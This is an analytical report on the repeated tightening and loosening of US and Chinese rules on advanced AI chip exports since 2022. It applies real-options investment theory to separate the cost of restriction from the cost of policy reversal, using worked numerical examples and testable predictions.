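# The costs of repeated reversals in AI chip policy for industry and safety planning

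## How AI chip rules have changed since 2022

AI chips are specialised processors that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run modern AI systems. Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get government permission to sell the more powerful ones to China. It has since widened that requirement, dropped parts of it, attached a fee and widened it again, while the Chinese government has set its own conditions on what Chinese companies may import. The US controls exist because computing power, or compute, limits how advanced an AI system a developer can build. They impose costs on the firms that sell, buy and host chips. Changing them repeatedly may impose a further cost, which is easy to confuse with the cost of the controls themselves.

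### Who makes, buys and licenses the chips

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips in dispute. Neither owns a factory to make them, so they send their designs to contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, and other firms package and test the chips. The memory that sits beside the processor comes largely from South Korea. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) cites a US trade determination that two Korean companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The buyers are mostly cloud companies and data centre operators, which use the chips themselves or rent them out. An AI developer in Beijing can therefore train a model on rented chips in Malaysia.

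An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, grants licences for AI chips, including chips from foreign factories that rely on US technology. BIS normally refuses applications it reviews under a presumption of denial, and judges each application on its facts under case-by-case review. The standard also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

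Most of the thresholds use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Roughly, TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips central to the policy changes, has a TPP of about 15,800.

US agencies ordinarily publish a draft rule, collect comments and then issue a final version. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, for the point that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. Chip rules usually take this form. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the normal requirements to give advance notice, take public comment and delay a rule's effective date. BIS has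 also used this exemption to bring an ordinary final rule into force on the day it was published. Procedurally, then, BIS can loosen a chip rule as quickly as it can tighten one, and can tighten it again just as quickly.

### From the first controls to an abandoned worldwide rule

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and equipment for making semiconductors. The chip provisions took effect two weeks later. As Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the controls cut off China's access to processors such as Nvidia's A100.

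A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023, extended the controls to more chips. Sellers then had to apply for a licence or reduce a chip's performance before shipping it, as Nvidia did with the H20. From 17 November 2023, sales anywhere in the world also required a licence if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of states under a US arms embargo.

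The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, moved policy in the same direction as these two rules. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the chip controls and added one on the weights of certain advanced AI models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework. Exporters had an unusually long time to comply, until 15 May 2025 for most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to a trade law firm's summary from the time, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

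In practice, the rule never bound anyone. In May 2025, the month in which most of its duties fell due, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. The rule stayed on the books in the meantime, and because it had also restated older guidance, exporters could not easily tell which parts of the older law still applied. They were unsure, for example, about the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) traces the industry's confusion directly to the May 2025 announcement. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of that year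 of doubt, but it is one of the clearest examples on record of a cost of reversal, because the requirement had never changed and firms were unsure of it because the government had dropped a different rule.

### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's permission

The rules on direct sales to China have changed more sharply. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, without advance notice, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, a chip Nvidia had designed solely to satisfy the previous rule. In July the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, and AMD received similar clearance for its MI308. In August the government added a 15 per cent fee on those sales, a condition with no real precedent in export control.

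The next loosening went further. On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips bound for China or Macau. The chips must score below 21,000 TPP and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An applicant must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert factory capacity from them;
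- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own users, including those who reach the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export.

The testing condition also exposes chips to a tariff. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore enters the United States on its way to China and incurs a 25 per cent US tariff on advanced chips that took effect in the same month.

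Case-by-case review was still far from free trade. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved about a quarter of the H200-class chips that Nvidia and AMD had requested in 21 applications (879,868 of more than 3.4 million). ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) attributes these figures to a House committee. They count approvals, which may not lead to sales.

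Chinese buyers also needed approval from their own government, which had been warning companies against American chips. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. Analysts consulted for Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw temporary relief for a shortage of training compute, with self-sufficiency in chips still the goal. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) found that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. Tencent and its subsidiaries held US approval for 150,000. Beijing required most of the US-licensed chips to stay outside the Chinese mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs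 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Companies planning around this trade therefore have to guess what two governments will do, since either can open or close it.

### Remote access and five more countries

Chinese companies could still lawfully rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying, which was the large remaining gap in the rules. This was lawful because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

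BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap. The government released this interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Exporters now need a licence, which BIS reviews case by case, to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H200 chips, which is a small cluster by current standards. The total covers all data centres that share workloads as one system, so operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer across sites. Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those run by online shops and social networks, are exempt.

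The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. In addition, the rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Since the start of 2025, a Malaysian-owned data centre has therefore faced a pending licence requirement, then no requirement, then one in force.

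Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold get a 90-day grace period to obtain a licence, and shipments already on their way get 30 days, on certain conditions. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal. If those assertions hold, an operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could face questions about its past conduct as well as its future business.

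In its account of the delay, the press release, BIS (2026), presents the rule as a response to advances in cloud computing. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) criticises the Commerce Department for leaving the Diffusion Rule unenforced and unreplaced for so long that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips flowed to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. This criticism concerns security, a reminder that companies are not the only ones who can lose from a reversal.

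On 20 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding approvals. The export rules appear not to have changed since. On 5 December *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a report by the aggregator AIAIAI.FYI on work by the chip research firm of the same name, gave deadlines of 21 December 2026 for goods in transit and 17 February 2027 for existing data centre services, based on the rule as published.

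| Date | Change | Direction | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First US controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter | Two weeks for the chip provisions |
| 25 October 2023 | More chips under control; licences for Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Tighter | 23 days from publication |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing | Tighter | Four months for most duties, a year for the rest |
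| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | None |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Looser | None |
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | Looser | None |
| August 2025 | 15 per cent fee on those sales | Tighter, within an opening | None |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200; 25 per cent tariff the same month | Looser, at a price | None for the licensing change |
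| July 2026 | China permits limited H200 imports on application | Looser | Officials told companies directly |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries; most of the Diffusion Rule rescinded | Tighter | Three days; 90 for existing services, 30 for goods in transit |

Two smaller changes loosened the rules only partly or temporarily. In November 2025 the government suspended the Affiliates Rule about six weeks after publishing it. The rule had extended existing trade restrictions to companies owned by restricted parties, and it is due to return when the suspension ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries but limited AI chips there to approved entities, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

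### Tariffs

Tariffs are a separate policy tool, but decisions about them have also been provisional. The 25 per cent duty of January 2026 applies to a narrow band of advanced processors and has seven exceptions, listed in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The most important exception is for US data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that this exception allowed US$143.2 billion of computer processing units to enter the country largely untaxed in the first half of 2026. A Commerce Department report that would help decide whether the exception survives was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August.

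In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government was planning a broad semiconductor tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In early December, President Trump warned companies without US factories of tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry, and the US Trade Representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean products. No company owes these duties yet, but anyone estimating the cost of a data centre for 2028 has to judge how likely they are to take effect.

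Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, that ending the data centre exception would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association has an interest in the answer. Its estimate also assumes that the tariff applies and everyone knows it, so it excludes the cost of waiting since July to find out whether the tariff will apply.

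### Separating the two costs

The cost of restriction is what a rule would cost if everyone expected it to stay in force. The cost of reversal is the extra cost that arises because the rule changes or may change.

Suppose a chip designer spends $3 billion developing a product for one foreign market, a sunk cost it cannot recover if sales are poor. The product earns $1 billion in every year that the market is open. We can compare how the company fares over ten years under different policies.

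| Policy over ten years | Sales income | Development cost | Stock written off | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily open | $10bn | $3bn | 0 | $7bn |
| Steadily strict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating yearly, on known dates | $5bn | $3bn | 0 | $2bn |
| Alternating yearly, without warning | $5bn | $3bn | $1bn | $1bn |

Under the strict policy, the company never develops the product, so its only loss is the $7 billion it would have gained under the open policy. The alternating policy is strict half the time, so if only average strictness mattered, the company would gain half as much as under the open policy, or $3.5 billion. Instead it gains $1 billion, and the $2.5 billion difference is the cost of reversal. The company loses $1.5 billion of this because it pays the full development cost for a product it can sell only half the time, which would happen even if the government had published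 every date in advance. It loses the other $1 billion because surprise closures leave it with unsold stock.

In general terms, write *s* for the share of time that the rule is strict, and V for the company's net gain under each policy:

- cost of restriction = *s* × (V_open − V_strict)
- cost of reversal = (1 − *s*) × V_open + *s* × V_strict − V_alternating

The two add up to everything that the company loses compared with steady openness, here $6 billion.

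Reversals do not always cost the company money. If customers bought two years' supply in each open year, the company would sell as much as under the open policy, but the restriction would achieve very little. The example also counts only one company's money, leaving out any security benefit of a strict rule and any gains to competitors.

In real cases, the cost of a restriction is hard to separate from the cost of reversing policy. Nvidia's losses in spring 2025 include both, and nobody can observe how the company would have done that year if the H20 had stayed legal or stayed banned. Most studies of export controls compare firms before and after a restriction, so they mainly estimate the cost of restriction.

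Licensing also creates uncertainty when the rules stay the same. Solidigm, a subsidiary of the Korean memory maker SK hynix, scrapped plans for two plants in New York state worth about $45 billion. SK hynix had counted on sales from its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for the plants, but had struggled to get US approval to ship chipmaking equipment there. According to Lee, the obstacle was a licence that had not been issued. The $45 billion is therefore hard to count as a cost of policy reversal, although a pending application and an unsettled rule may feel much the same to people at the company.

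### Planned tightening and the long-run trend

A reversal undoes something that people had reason to rely on. Tightening the rules does not always do this. If a government lowers thresholds on dates it announced in advance, firms bear the cost of the restriction but can plan around it, and a transition period helps further. The October 2023 controls built on those of October 2022, so they were not a reversal, even if the details surprised people. The April 2025 license requirement for the H20 was a reversal, at least from Nvidia's side, because the company had built the chip to comply with the rule then in force.

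The same rule can be a different type of change for different firms. To a chip exporter, the remote-access rule of November 2026 looks like what BIS calls it, a logical extension of existing controls, but for a data centre operator in Singapore with Chinese tenants, it overturns 17 years of official advice. Long notice also does not guarantee that a rule will be enforced. The Diffusion Rule came with the longest notice of any change in the table, and the firms that prepared for it earliest wasted the most effort.

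Morrison Foerster sees a clear overall direction, writing that BIS has "progressively—albeit in fits and starts—expanded" its controls on advanced computing and chipmaking since October 2022. There is good evidence for this in the reach of the rules. They began with shipments to China, then covered Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and now cover the rental of chips in third countries and sales to five states under no embargo. The only part of this expansion that later loosening undid was worldwide licensing, which never took effect.

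The case for a steady trend is weaker for the chips themselves. The 2022 controls cut China off from the A100. The January 2026 policy lets Chinese buyers apply, with a fair chance of success, for the H200, which is about three times as powerful on the TPP measure. Few H200s have arrived, and because chips improve quickly, a higher limit may still leave Chinese buyers as far behind the best available hardware as before. Still, the legal limit for companies that sell chips directly to China fell and then rose substantially within a year, so they have much less reason to expect a steady trend than companies that rent chips out in Malaysia.

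## What investment theory predicts when a rule may be reversed

A company that might build a plant for an export market can build it now, decide against it, or wait. Business schools usually teach companies to invest if the present value of the expected income is at least as large as the cost, a rule that covers only the first two choices. From about 1980, economists worked out the value of being able to wait. Their work is the main theoretical reason to think that an unsettled export rule imposes costs beyond those of a strict one. It also suggests that this extra cost is sometimes tiny, and that uncertainty sometimes makes companies invest sooner.

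### What waiting is worth

The argument assumes that the spending is a sunk cost and that the company can postpone it. Pindyck (1990) sets out both assumptions in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a survey of the early literature, and uses a steel plant as an example of a sunk cost. The owner can sell the plant, but if demand for steel has collapsed, the only likely buyers are other steel companies facing the same collapse. A chip design made for the Chinese market is similarly hard to resell, because a ban that makes it useless to its owner makes it useless to every other company under the ban.

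A company that can postpone such spending holds a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to invest later, when it knows more. Investing uses up the option, so the company should count the option's value as a cost of investing today. The usual rule leaves this cost out.

Suppose a plant costs 100 and brings in its first year's income of 10 immediately. After a year, the government will decide whether the company may export. The plant will then be worth 180 if exports are allowed and 60 if they are not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company's annual discount rate is 10 per cent.

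- Investing now gains −100 + 10 + (½ × 180 + ½ × 60)/1.1 = 19.1.
- Waiting, and building only if exports are open, gains ½ × (180 − 100)/1.1 = 36.4.

Under the usual investment rule, the company would build because the gain of 19.1 is positive, but it would gain more by waiting. If the two outcomes were closer together, at 130 and 110, the average would still be 120 and investing now would still gain 19.1, but waiting would gain only 18.2. The company still wouldn't know which chip rule will apply, but it would build under either one, so finding out first wouldn't change its decision.

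*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, published 1983) gives the general rule that a company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the investment will soon prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the first example, delay costs 0.9, because the company gives up 10 of income but saves 9.1 by paying the 100 a year later. Building now carries an even chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 18.2 in today's money. Waiting is therefore worth 17.3 more than building now.

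The plant's value in an open market does not affect this comparison. If it were 500 instead of 180, both strategies would be worth 145.5 more and the company would still wait. A government that wants companies to build under uncertain rules would therefore do better to limit their losses than to increase their possible gains. In this example, a long transition period that raised the plant's value in a closed market from 60 to just above 98 would be enough to make the company build now.

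The example does not assume that the company dislikes risk. Hedging would not change the decision. Pindyck considers a similar case, a factory whose product may rise or fall in price, and finds that an owner who hedges the price in a futures market still does better to wait.

### How much of the loss comes from not knowing

We can use the same numbers to separate the cost of restriction from the cost of reversal. If the company knew today that exports would be open, it would build at once and gain 73.6. If it knew they would be closed, it would not build and would gain nothing. The average of the two is 36.8, and the company that has to wait a year gains 36.4. The even chance of closure is a cost of restriction, and it costs the company 36.8 compared with certain openness. The cost of reversal is the further 0.5 the company loses by not knowing for a year.

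That number is surprisingly small, and it depends on the plant's modest first-year income. If first-year income is 27, which is more plausible in a market as strong as the one for AI chips, building now and waiting are almost equally good, and the cost of not knowing rises to about 9. At even higher incomes, the company builds immediately and sometimes regrets it. A pause in investment is therefore a poor measure of what uncertainty costs a company, because companies pause when waiting costs them little.

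Uncertainty can raise a company's market value even as it lowers investment. Pindyck points to oil companies in the mid-1980s, which paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. The leases were options to develop the oil fields, and uncertainty about the oil price made them more valuable while giving companies a reason to delay development.

These figures again count only one company's money. They leave out the year of business its suppliers and customers may lose, and whatever the government gains by keeping its choice open.

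### How far value must exceed cost

Uncertainty rarely clears up on a single day. McDonald and Siegel asked in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, final version 1986) when a company should invest in a project whose value rises and falls at random indefinitely. Dixit and Pindyck later made this problem central to their textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Call the value of the finished project V and its sunk cost I. Suppose the company decides to invest as soon as V reaches some target C. It will then gain C − I, but perhaps only after many years, so it must discount the gain. If V moves at random in proportion to its size, the expected discount factor works out as (V/C)^b, where b is a number greater than 1. The company picks the target that makes

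(C − I) × (V/C)^b

as large as possible. A higher target means a larger gain that arrives later. The best target, V*, satisfies

V*/I = b/(b − 1)

where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V* is the project value at which the company should invest, and I is the sunk cost.
- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility of the project's value, measured as the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes.
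- δ (delta) is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of V. It covers the income that the company gives up and the value that it loses as rivals enter.

Since b is greater than 1, V* always exceeds I. The table gives V*/I for an interest rate of 4 per cent.

| Volatility (σ) | Waiting costs 4% a year | Waiting costs 8% a year | Waiting costs 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
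| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 1.78 | 1.27 |

McDonald and Siegel found that, under ordinary assumptions, a company should wait to invest until a project is worth twice what it costs. This is the best-known result in this literature, and it appears as 2.00 in the first column. Companies may also build smaller. In Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, moderate uncertainty makes the best capacity much smaller than it would be if the company could undo the investment.

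Much of the AI chip business probably belongs nearer the right-hand column. McDonald and Siegel describe an unprotected innovator whose product rivals will copy and may suddenly make obsolete. Such a company loses a lot by waiting, so uncertainty raises its investment threshold by only a few per cent or a few tens of per cent. A site with a secure power connection keeps its value better, so its owner can wait longer.

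The formula suits uncertainty about demand better than uncertainty about rules. A project's value may change a little every week with demand, but an export rule usually stays the same for months and then changes in a day.

### One pending decision

Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, studies a firm that knows the date of a tax change but not the new rate. The firm receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new plants, and can store them, but it can set each project's scale only once. Stokey proves that the firm should always stop investing for some time before the change, then carry out the saved projects. Less uncertainty shortens the pause, but only knowing the new rate in advance removes it.

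In her numerical example, the tax rate is 20 per cent, and in six months it will rise to either 22 or 42 per cent, with nearly even odds. The firm stops investing at once. About six weeks before the change, it also stops paying dividends and begins to save cash. When it learns the new rate, it invests in a burst in either case. The burst is larger under the lower tax because the firm then wants to spend more on each project. It runs short of cash and has to finish the last few projects a little later.

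The burst of investment after a strict decision helps separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of uncertainty about it. A restriction alone would keep investment low once it took effect, so if investment jumps, companies must have been waiting for the decision as well as fearing it. The jump can occur only if the postponed projects are still worth doing. A 42 per cent tax leaves a firm with a reason to invest, but a complete export ban might not.

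In Bernanke's own example, an energy cartel forms, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which pay best if it survives. For a while they may build neither, although both would earn something and their idle resources earn nothing. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to look permanent, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines. A Chinese developer deciding whether to build its software around American or domestic chips faces a similar choice.

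Higher profits need not end such a pause. Bernanke considers a case in which the return on energy-using machines grows a thousandfold without the cartel and tenfold with it, while the return on energy-saving machines grows a hundredfold. Investment would probably stop, because the gap between right and wrong choices would have grown even faster than the returns. Rapid growth in the AI market therefore does not guarantee that companies will ignore an unsettled rule, although they would give up more profit by waiting.

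Timing also affects whether firms wait. When the tax change in Stokey's model arrives on a random date, the firm saves up projects only if the change is likely to come fairly soon. Bernanke likewise finds that uncertainty does not delay investment if nobody expects it to shrink soon, because investors would learn nothing by waiting. The US exception from chip tariffs for data centres, on which a government report is overdue, comes close to meeting these conditions for a pause, while vague talk of a broad semiconductor tariff at some later date meets them much less well.

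### Changes that make companies hurry

Uncertain policy can also bring investment forward. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1994) observed that tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then jump. They found that this kind of uncertainty speeds up investment, while uncertainty about prices slows it. In the published version, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) concluded more cautiously that investment can happen sooner, and total investment can increase, as tax uncertainty rises.

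Suppose a project is worth 115 and costs 100, and the government offers a tax credit of 10 to companies that invest this year. Investing now gains 25. If the credit is certain to continue, investing next year gains 22.7 in today's money. If there is an even chance that the credit will end, waiting gains only 18.2. The uncertainty raises the loss from waiting from 2.3 to 6.8, which gives the company more reason to invest now.

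The company hurries because it keeps the credit after the rule changes. An exporter has no such protection, because its plant loses its market when exports are cut off. Chip buyers, however, generally keep the chips they already have when further sales are banned. Uncertainty about the same rule can therefore lead a chip designer to hold back on investment and its customers to stockpile. Data centre operators fall in between, since they keep their chips but can still lose their Chinese customers to a rule on remote access.

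The direction of the effect also depends on the current rule. A company hurries to invest when the rule is favourable and may end, but waits when it is unfavourable and may improve. Firms could therefore rush in 2025 and stall in 2026 without changing their beliefs about the government, and a researcher who averaged the two periods would find no effect.

McDonald and Siegel reach a related result for a project whose value may suddenly fall to zero and stay there. The value of the finished project already reflects this risk, but a company that waits may also lose the opportunity before it has earned anything. A greater chance of collapse therefore works like a higher interest rate and lowers the threshold. In the table's central case, a 10 per cent yearly chance of collapse would lower the threshold from 2.00 to about 1.46.

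### Rules that keep switching

Chip rules have changed repeatedly, so a company cannot assume that the next decision will be final. A simple model can illustrate how this affects the value of waiting, but nobody has fitted it to data on chip companies.

Let *s* now stand for the yearly rate at which the rule flips, in either direction. A rule then lasts 1/*s* years on average: ten years if *s* is 0.1, and one year if *s* is 1. Let D be the difference between a plant's yearly profit under an open rule and under a closed one, and *r* the discount rate. The value of the plant under each rule satisfies:

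- *r* × V_open = profit when open − *s* × (V_open − V_closed)
- *r* × V_closed = profit when closed + *s* × (V_open − V_closed)

The last term in each line is the expected loss or gain from a flip. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V_open − V_closed = D/(*r* + 2*s*).

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, starting under an open rule is worth 10D more than starting under a closed one if the rule never changes, 3.33D more if rules last ten years on average, and 0.48D more if they last one year on average. The average of the two starting values is the same in all three cases. Frequent switching makes today's rule matter less because neither rule lasts long.

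Applying this to the earlier plant changes the investment decision. The values of 180 and 60 were calculated for a permanent rule, and the gap of 120 between them corresponds to a yearly profit difference of 12. The next table keeps that difference and varies only how long people expect a rule to last.

| Average life of a rule | Value next year if open | Value next year if closed | Gain from investing now | Gain from waiting |
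|---|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 180 | 60 | 19.1 | 36.4 |
| Ten years | 140 | 100 | 19.1 | 18.2 |
| One year | 122.9 | 117.1 | 19.1 | 18.2 |

The company waits only if it believes the coming decision will last. If rules lasted ten years, the plant would just cover its cost even after bad news, so the company would have no reason to wait. If the plant cost somewhat more, at 105, it would be worth waiting for a ten-year decision but still not for a one-year decision. Frequent reversals may therefore end the pauses that a single reversal causes, instead of delaying investment further with every change.

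The costs then appear elsewhere, mainly in what companies build. Suppose a company can build a specialised plant, which earns 20 a year when exports are open and nothing when they are closed, or a flexible plant, which costs the same and earns 12 a year under either rule. The flexible plant is always worth 120. If exports are open today, the specialised plant is worth 200 if the company expects the rule to be permanent, 133 if it expects rules to last ten years, and 105 if it expects them to last one year. The company switches to the flexible plant once it expects rules to last less than five years. It then makes 8 less profit in every year that exports are open, and this loss would not show up as a pause or a cancelled project.

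Nvidia's H20 chip was a specialised investment. A chip that sells everywhere, or a data centre with tenants from several countries, is closer to the flexible plant. Bernanke suggested extending his model to include flexible but more expensive technologies, though he did not work out the extension.

Companies also have to learn *s* from experience. If the owner of the first plant under an open rule learns that rules last ten years instead of for ever, the plant's value falls by 40, from 180 to 140. Learning that they last only one year lowers it by another 17. The early reversals may therefore do the most damage to companies already in the market, because those companies had trusted the rule.

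A fuller model partly supports the idea that frequent switching is less harmful than it looks. Hopenhayn and Muniagurria (1996), in *Policy Variability and Economic Growth*, study an economy in which the government switches an investment subsidy on and off. More frequent switching probably lowers growth, but it need not make people worse off, because investment rates differ less between the two regimes and consumption fluctuates less. This is one of the few results about reversal itself rather than the level of the policy. However, it applies to an economy-wide subsidy, and withdrawing a subsidy does not leave companies with stocks of chips they may no longer sell, as a reversal in chip policy can.

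### Building times, rivals and the cost of returning

In the models so far, a plant is ready as soon as the company pays for it. Building actually takes time, which could raise or lower the threshold for investing. Pindyck describes a model he developed with Majd in which a company can stop construction and resume it later. In that model, slower construction raises the threshold because the company knows less about what the finished project will be worth. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) showed that long delays can instead lower it. A company that waits for good news before it starts building misses several good years during construction, while one that starts early can limit its losses by abandoning the project if the news is bad.

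Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworks the Bar-Ilan and Strange model to obtain an exact solution. Uncertainty reduces investment when building times are short, but when they are long, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. Longer building times widen the range over which it rises. In an extreme case in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, where building takes long enough and the company does not discount the future, the company should choose the same timing and size as it would under certainty.

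The switching model suggests why. If a plant takes three years to build and exports are open today, the chance that they will be open on completion is 77 per cent when rules last ten years on average, but 50 per cent when they last one year. In the second case, the company can infer almost nothing from the current rule about the rule under which it will sell, and it could infer no more from next year's.

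Competition more directly weakens the case for waiting. The firm in Stokey's model can postpone a project because rivals are unlikely to take it. If several investors could carry out the same project immediately, they would race to be first. Stokey notes that a moderate risk of losing a project to a rival would not overturn her result, and she expects longer delays in industries with highly differentiated products. Mason and Weeds (2005) find in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* that greater uncertainty can lead the first mover in a two-firm market to invest earlier, because it can raise the value of moving first by more than the value of following.

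It is hard to say which description fits AI chips. Nvidia's designs are highly differentiated, and no other company can build them. But its customers in China can buy domestic chips instead, so rivals can compete for the sales those designs were meant to win. Similarly, a data centre operator may have exclusive use of its site and power connection but still have to compete for tenants.

Leaving a market and returning to it also cost money. Pindyck summarises a model by Dixit (1989) in which a company pays a sum k to enter a market and a sum l to leave. Without uncertainty, it enters when the price exceeds its running cost by the yearly interest on k, and leaves when the price falls below its running cost by the yearly interest on l. Uncertainty widens the gap between these two prices, and companies neither enter nor leave while the price is in that gap. Economists call this hysteresis, an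 effect that outlasts its cause. Many copper mines that opened in the 1970s, when prices were high, stayed open in the mid-1980s, when real prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression.

For export controls, hysteresis means that lifting a restriction may not restore the trade. An American supplier that has closed its China business must pay to rebuild it, and a Chinese customer that has rewritten its software for domestic chips must pay to change back. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments would fit the theory, but Beijing's limits on imports could explain it just as well.

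Under the switching model, a company shut out of a market should keep its idle sales and engineering team if the team's yearly cost is less than *s* times the cost of assembling a new one when the market reopens. If a new team would cost $100 million, the company can justify spending up to $100 million a year on the idle one when rules last one year on average, but only up to $10 million when they last ten. Frequent reversals therefore lead companies to pay for idle teams that they would disband under a permanent ban.

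Most of these models also assume that the rule is unrelated to how good the product is, which fits chip controls badly because the US thresholds depend on performance. Brusco and Glass show that this kind of connection matters for taxes, because expected returns fall if the burden is heavier when firms are more productive. In their data, the burden was lighter when firms were more productive, which encouraged investment about as much as a 1 per cent subsidy would.

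Chip controls probably work the other way. Suppose a design has an even chance of being worth 200 or 100 in an open market, and the market is open half the time. The expected value is 75 if closures are unrelated to the design's quality, but only 50 if the government closes the market exactly when the design turns out well. Companies would then invest less even if they could not wait, and researchers who only counted rule changes would miss the reason.

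### Predictions that data could refute

The theory does not predict that reversals always reduce investment, so a fall in investment after a rule change would confirm very little. Some narrower predictions are easier to test:

1. Investment in projects that only one company can carry out should dip before a decision with a known date and jump afterwards, even if the decision is strict, as long as the projects remain profitable. If it recovers only when the rules loosen, companies were probably responding to the restriction.
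2. The dip should be deeper for specialised assets than for those that a company can resell or use elsewhere, and shallow where rivals could take the opportunity. Equal dips everywhere would point to some other cause, such as a general fall in demand.
3. Buyers who can keep what they have bought should speed up their purchases when a loose rule looks likely to end. If they slow down along with the sellers, the Hassett and Metcalf mechanism is not at work.
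4. As reversals become more frequent, each one should move share prices and investment plans less. For the same yearly profits, going from ten-year rules to one-year rules should shrink the reaction to about a seventh. Reactions that stay as large as before would suggest that investors still expect each new rule to last.
5. After a long closure, sales should stay below their earlier level for some time, even if both governments allow the trade and customers have the money. A quick return would mean that the costs of re-entry are small.

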